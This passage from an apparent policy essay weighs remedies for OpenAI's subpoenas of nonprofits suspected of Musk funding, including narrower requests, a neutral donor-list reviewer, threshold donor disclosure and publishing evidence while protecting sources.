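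If a company questions a group before issuing a subpoena, it may warn a real front, which could start deleting messages, and the group risks little by giving a false answer in an ordinary letter. The company can reduce the first problem by also asking the group to preserve its records, and the second by requesting a signed statement under penalty of perjury. It then has to take the answer seriously. OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō after both had answered its questions about Musk, and other nonprofits may conclude that cooperating gains them nothing. Critics who want companies to ask first also need to give better answers than the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which gave OpenAI two donors' names and no amounts when OpenAI wrote to it.

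Narrow requests help even when a company has good reason to use a subpoena. A request limited to money and instructions from Musk, his companies and anyone acting for them would have left out the former employees, the legislative offices and nearly all of Encode's work on SB 53. A narrow request can miss a donor who hides behind a name it doesn't list, but the company could send a second request if the first turned up something odd.

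Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI pay the nonprofits' legal fees. This would have cost OpenAI very little by its own standards and given its lawyers a reason to ask only for what they needed.

### A neutral reviewer of donor lists

A group that fears for its donors and a company that distrusts the group's word could both use an outsider, such as a retired judge. The review could work like this:

1. The company and the group agree on a short list of suspected backers, including companies and foundations that they control.
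2. The reviewer receives the complete donor list and bank records, and promises to keep them confidential.
3. If a large gift came through an intermediary, the reviewer asks where the money originated.
4. The reviewer tells the company only whether anyone on the agreed list gave money, and if so how much and when.

This would answer the question about Musk without giving OpenAI any unrelated donor's name. It would be more convincing than a denial, though some donors might object to even one stranger seeing their names. The reviewer's fee could easily be more than a one-person charity can afford, so the company that wants the answer should pay it, and both sides should choose the reviewer together.

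The hardest part would be agreeing on the list. If the list included investors in any competitor, the reviewer would have to report Jaan Tallinn's grants to Encode and the Midas Project, because he invested in Anthropic. Those grants are already public and do not make either group a front, but a company could present them as a discovery. A review of payments would also miss a backer who gave instructions or information rather than money.

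### Publishing donors

Disclosure tells voters and officials who is paying for a campaign, and it also takes away the accuser's best material. The groups in the Pfau experiment lost their credibility when someone else revealed their sponsors, whereas the French and Dutch doctors hardly reacted to a funder named from the start. Watchdogs that demand openness from AI companies also look inconsistent if they refuse to say who funds them.

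The case for privacy is also strong. An engineer at OpenAI who gives $200 to one of its critics might reasonably fear losing her job, and a supplier might fear losing a contract. A hostile company can use a donor list to choose whom to pressure, and a group cannot take the list back once it is out. Full disclosure could therefore lead more people to believe a group but fewer to fund it, which would reduce the harm to its credibility but make it easier to silence.

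Naming only donors who give more than, say, $5,000 would avoid much of this conflict. It would disclose the gifts most likely to influence a small group and keep the engineer's $200 private. If the Midas Project received Tallinn's $31,000 grant in 2024, naming him alone would have disclosed the source of more than 40 percent of its income that year. Large foundations would lose little, since they often publish their grants anyway. A rich backer could still split a gift among several people, so the group would also have to ask its larger donors whether the money was their own.

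### Publishing the evidence

A critic can make its backer matter less by giving readers the documents. Kesselheim and his colleagues similarly thought that in medicine, disclosure of funding was important, but open data, published trial plans and independent checks of the results were more fundamental. Yet they found that doctors marked down company-funded trials even when the methods were good, which suggests a limit to this approach. Documents probably help most with readers who will open them, such as reporters and officials' staff.

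Publishing the evidence takes time and can bring legal trouble if the documents are confidential. It can also expose sources. If a claim depends on a former employee who is afraid of OpenAI, the evidence may identify that person even with the name removed. A group can instead show its notes to a reporter at an established newspaper, who can confirm that the source exists and was in a position to know. Readers then have to trust the newspaper instead of the group, and one more person knows the source's name.
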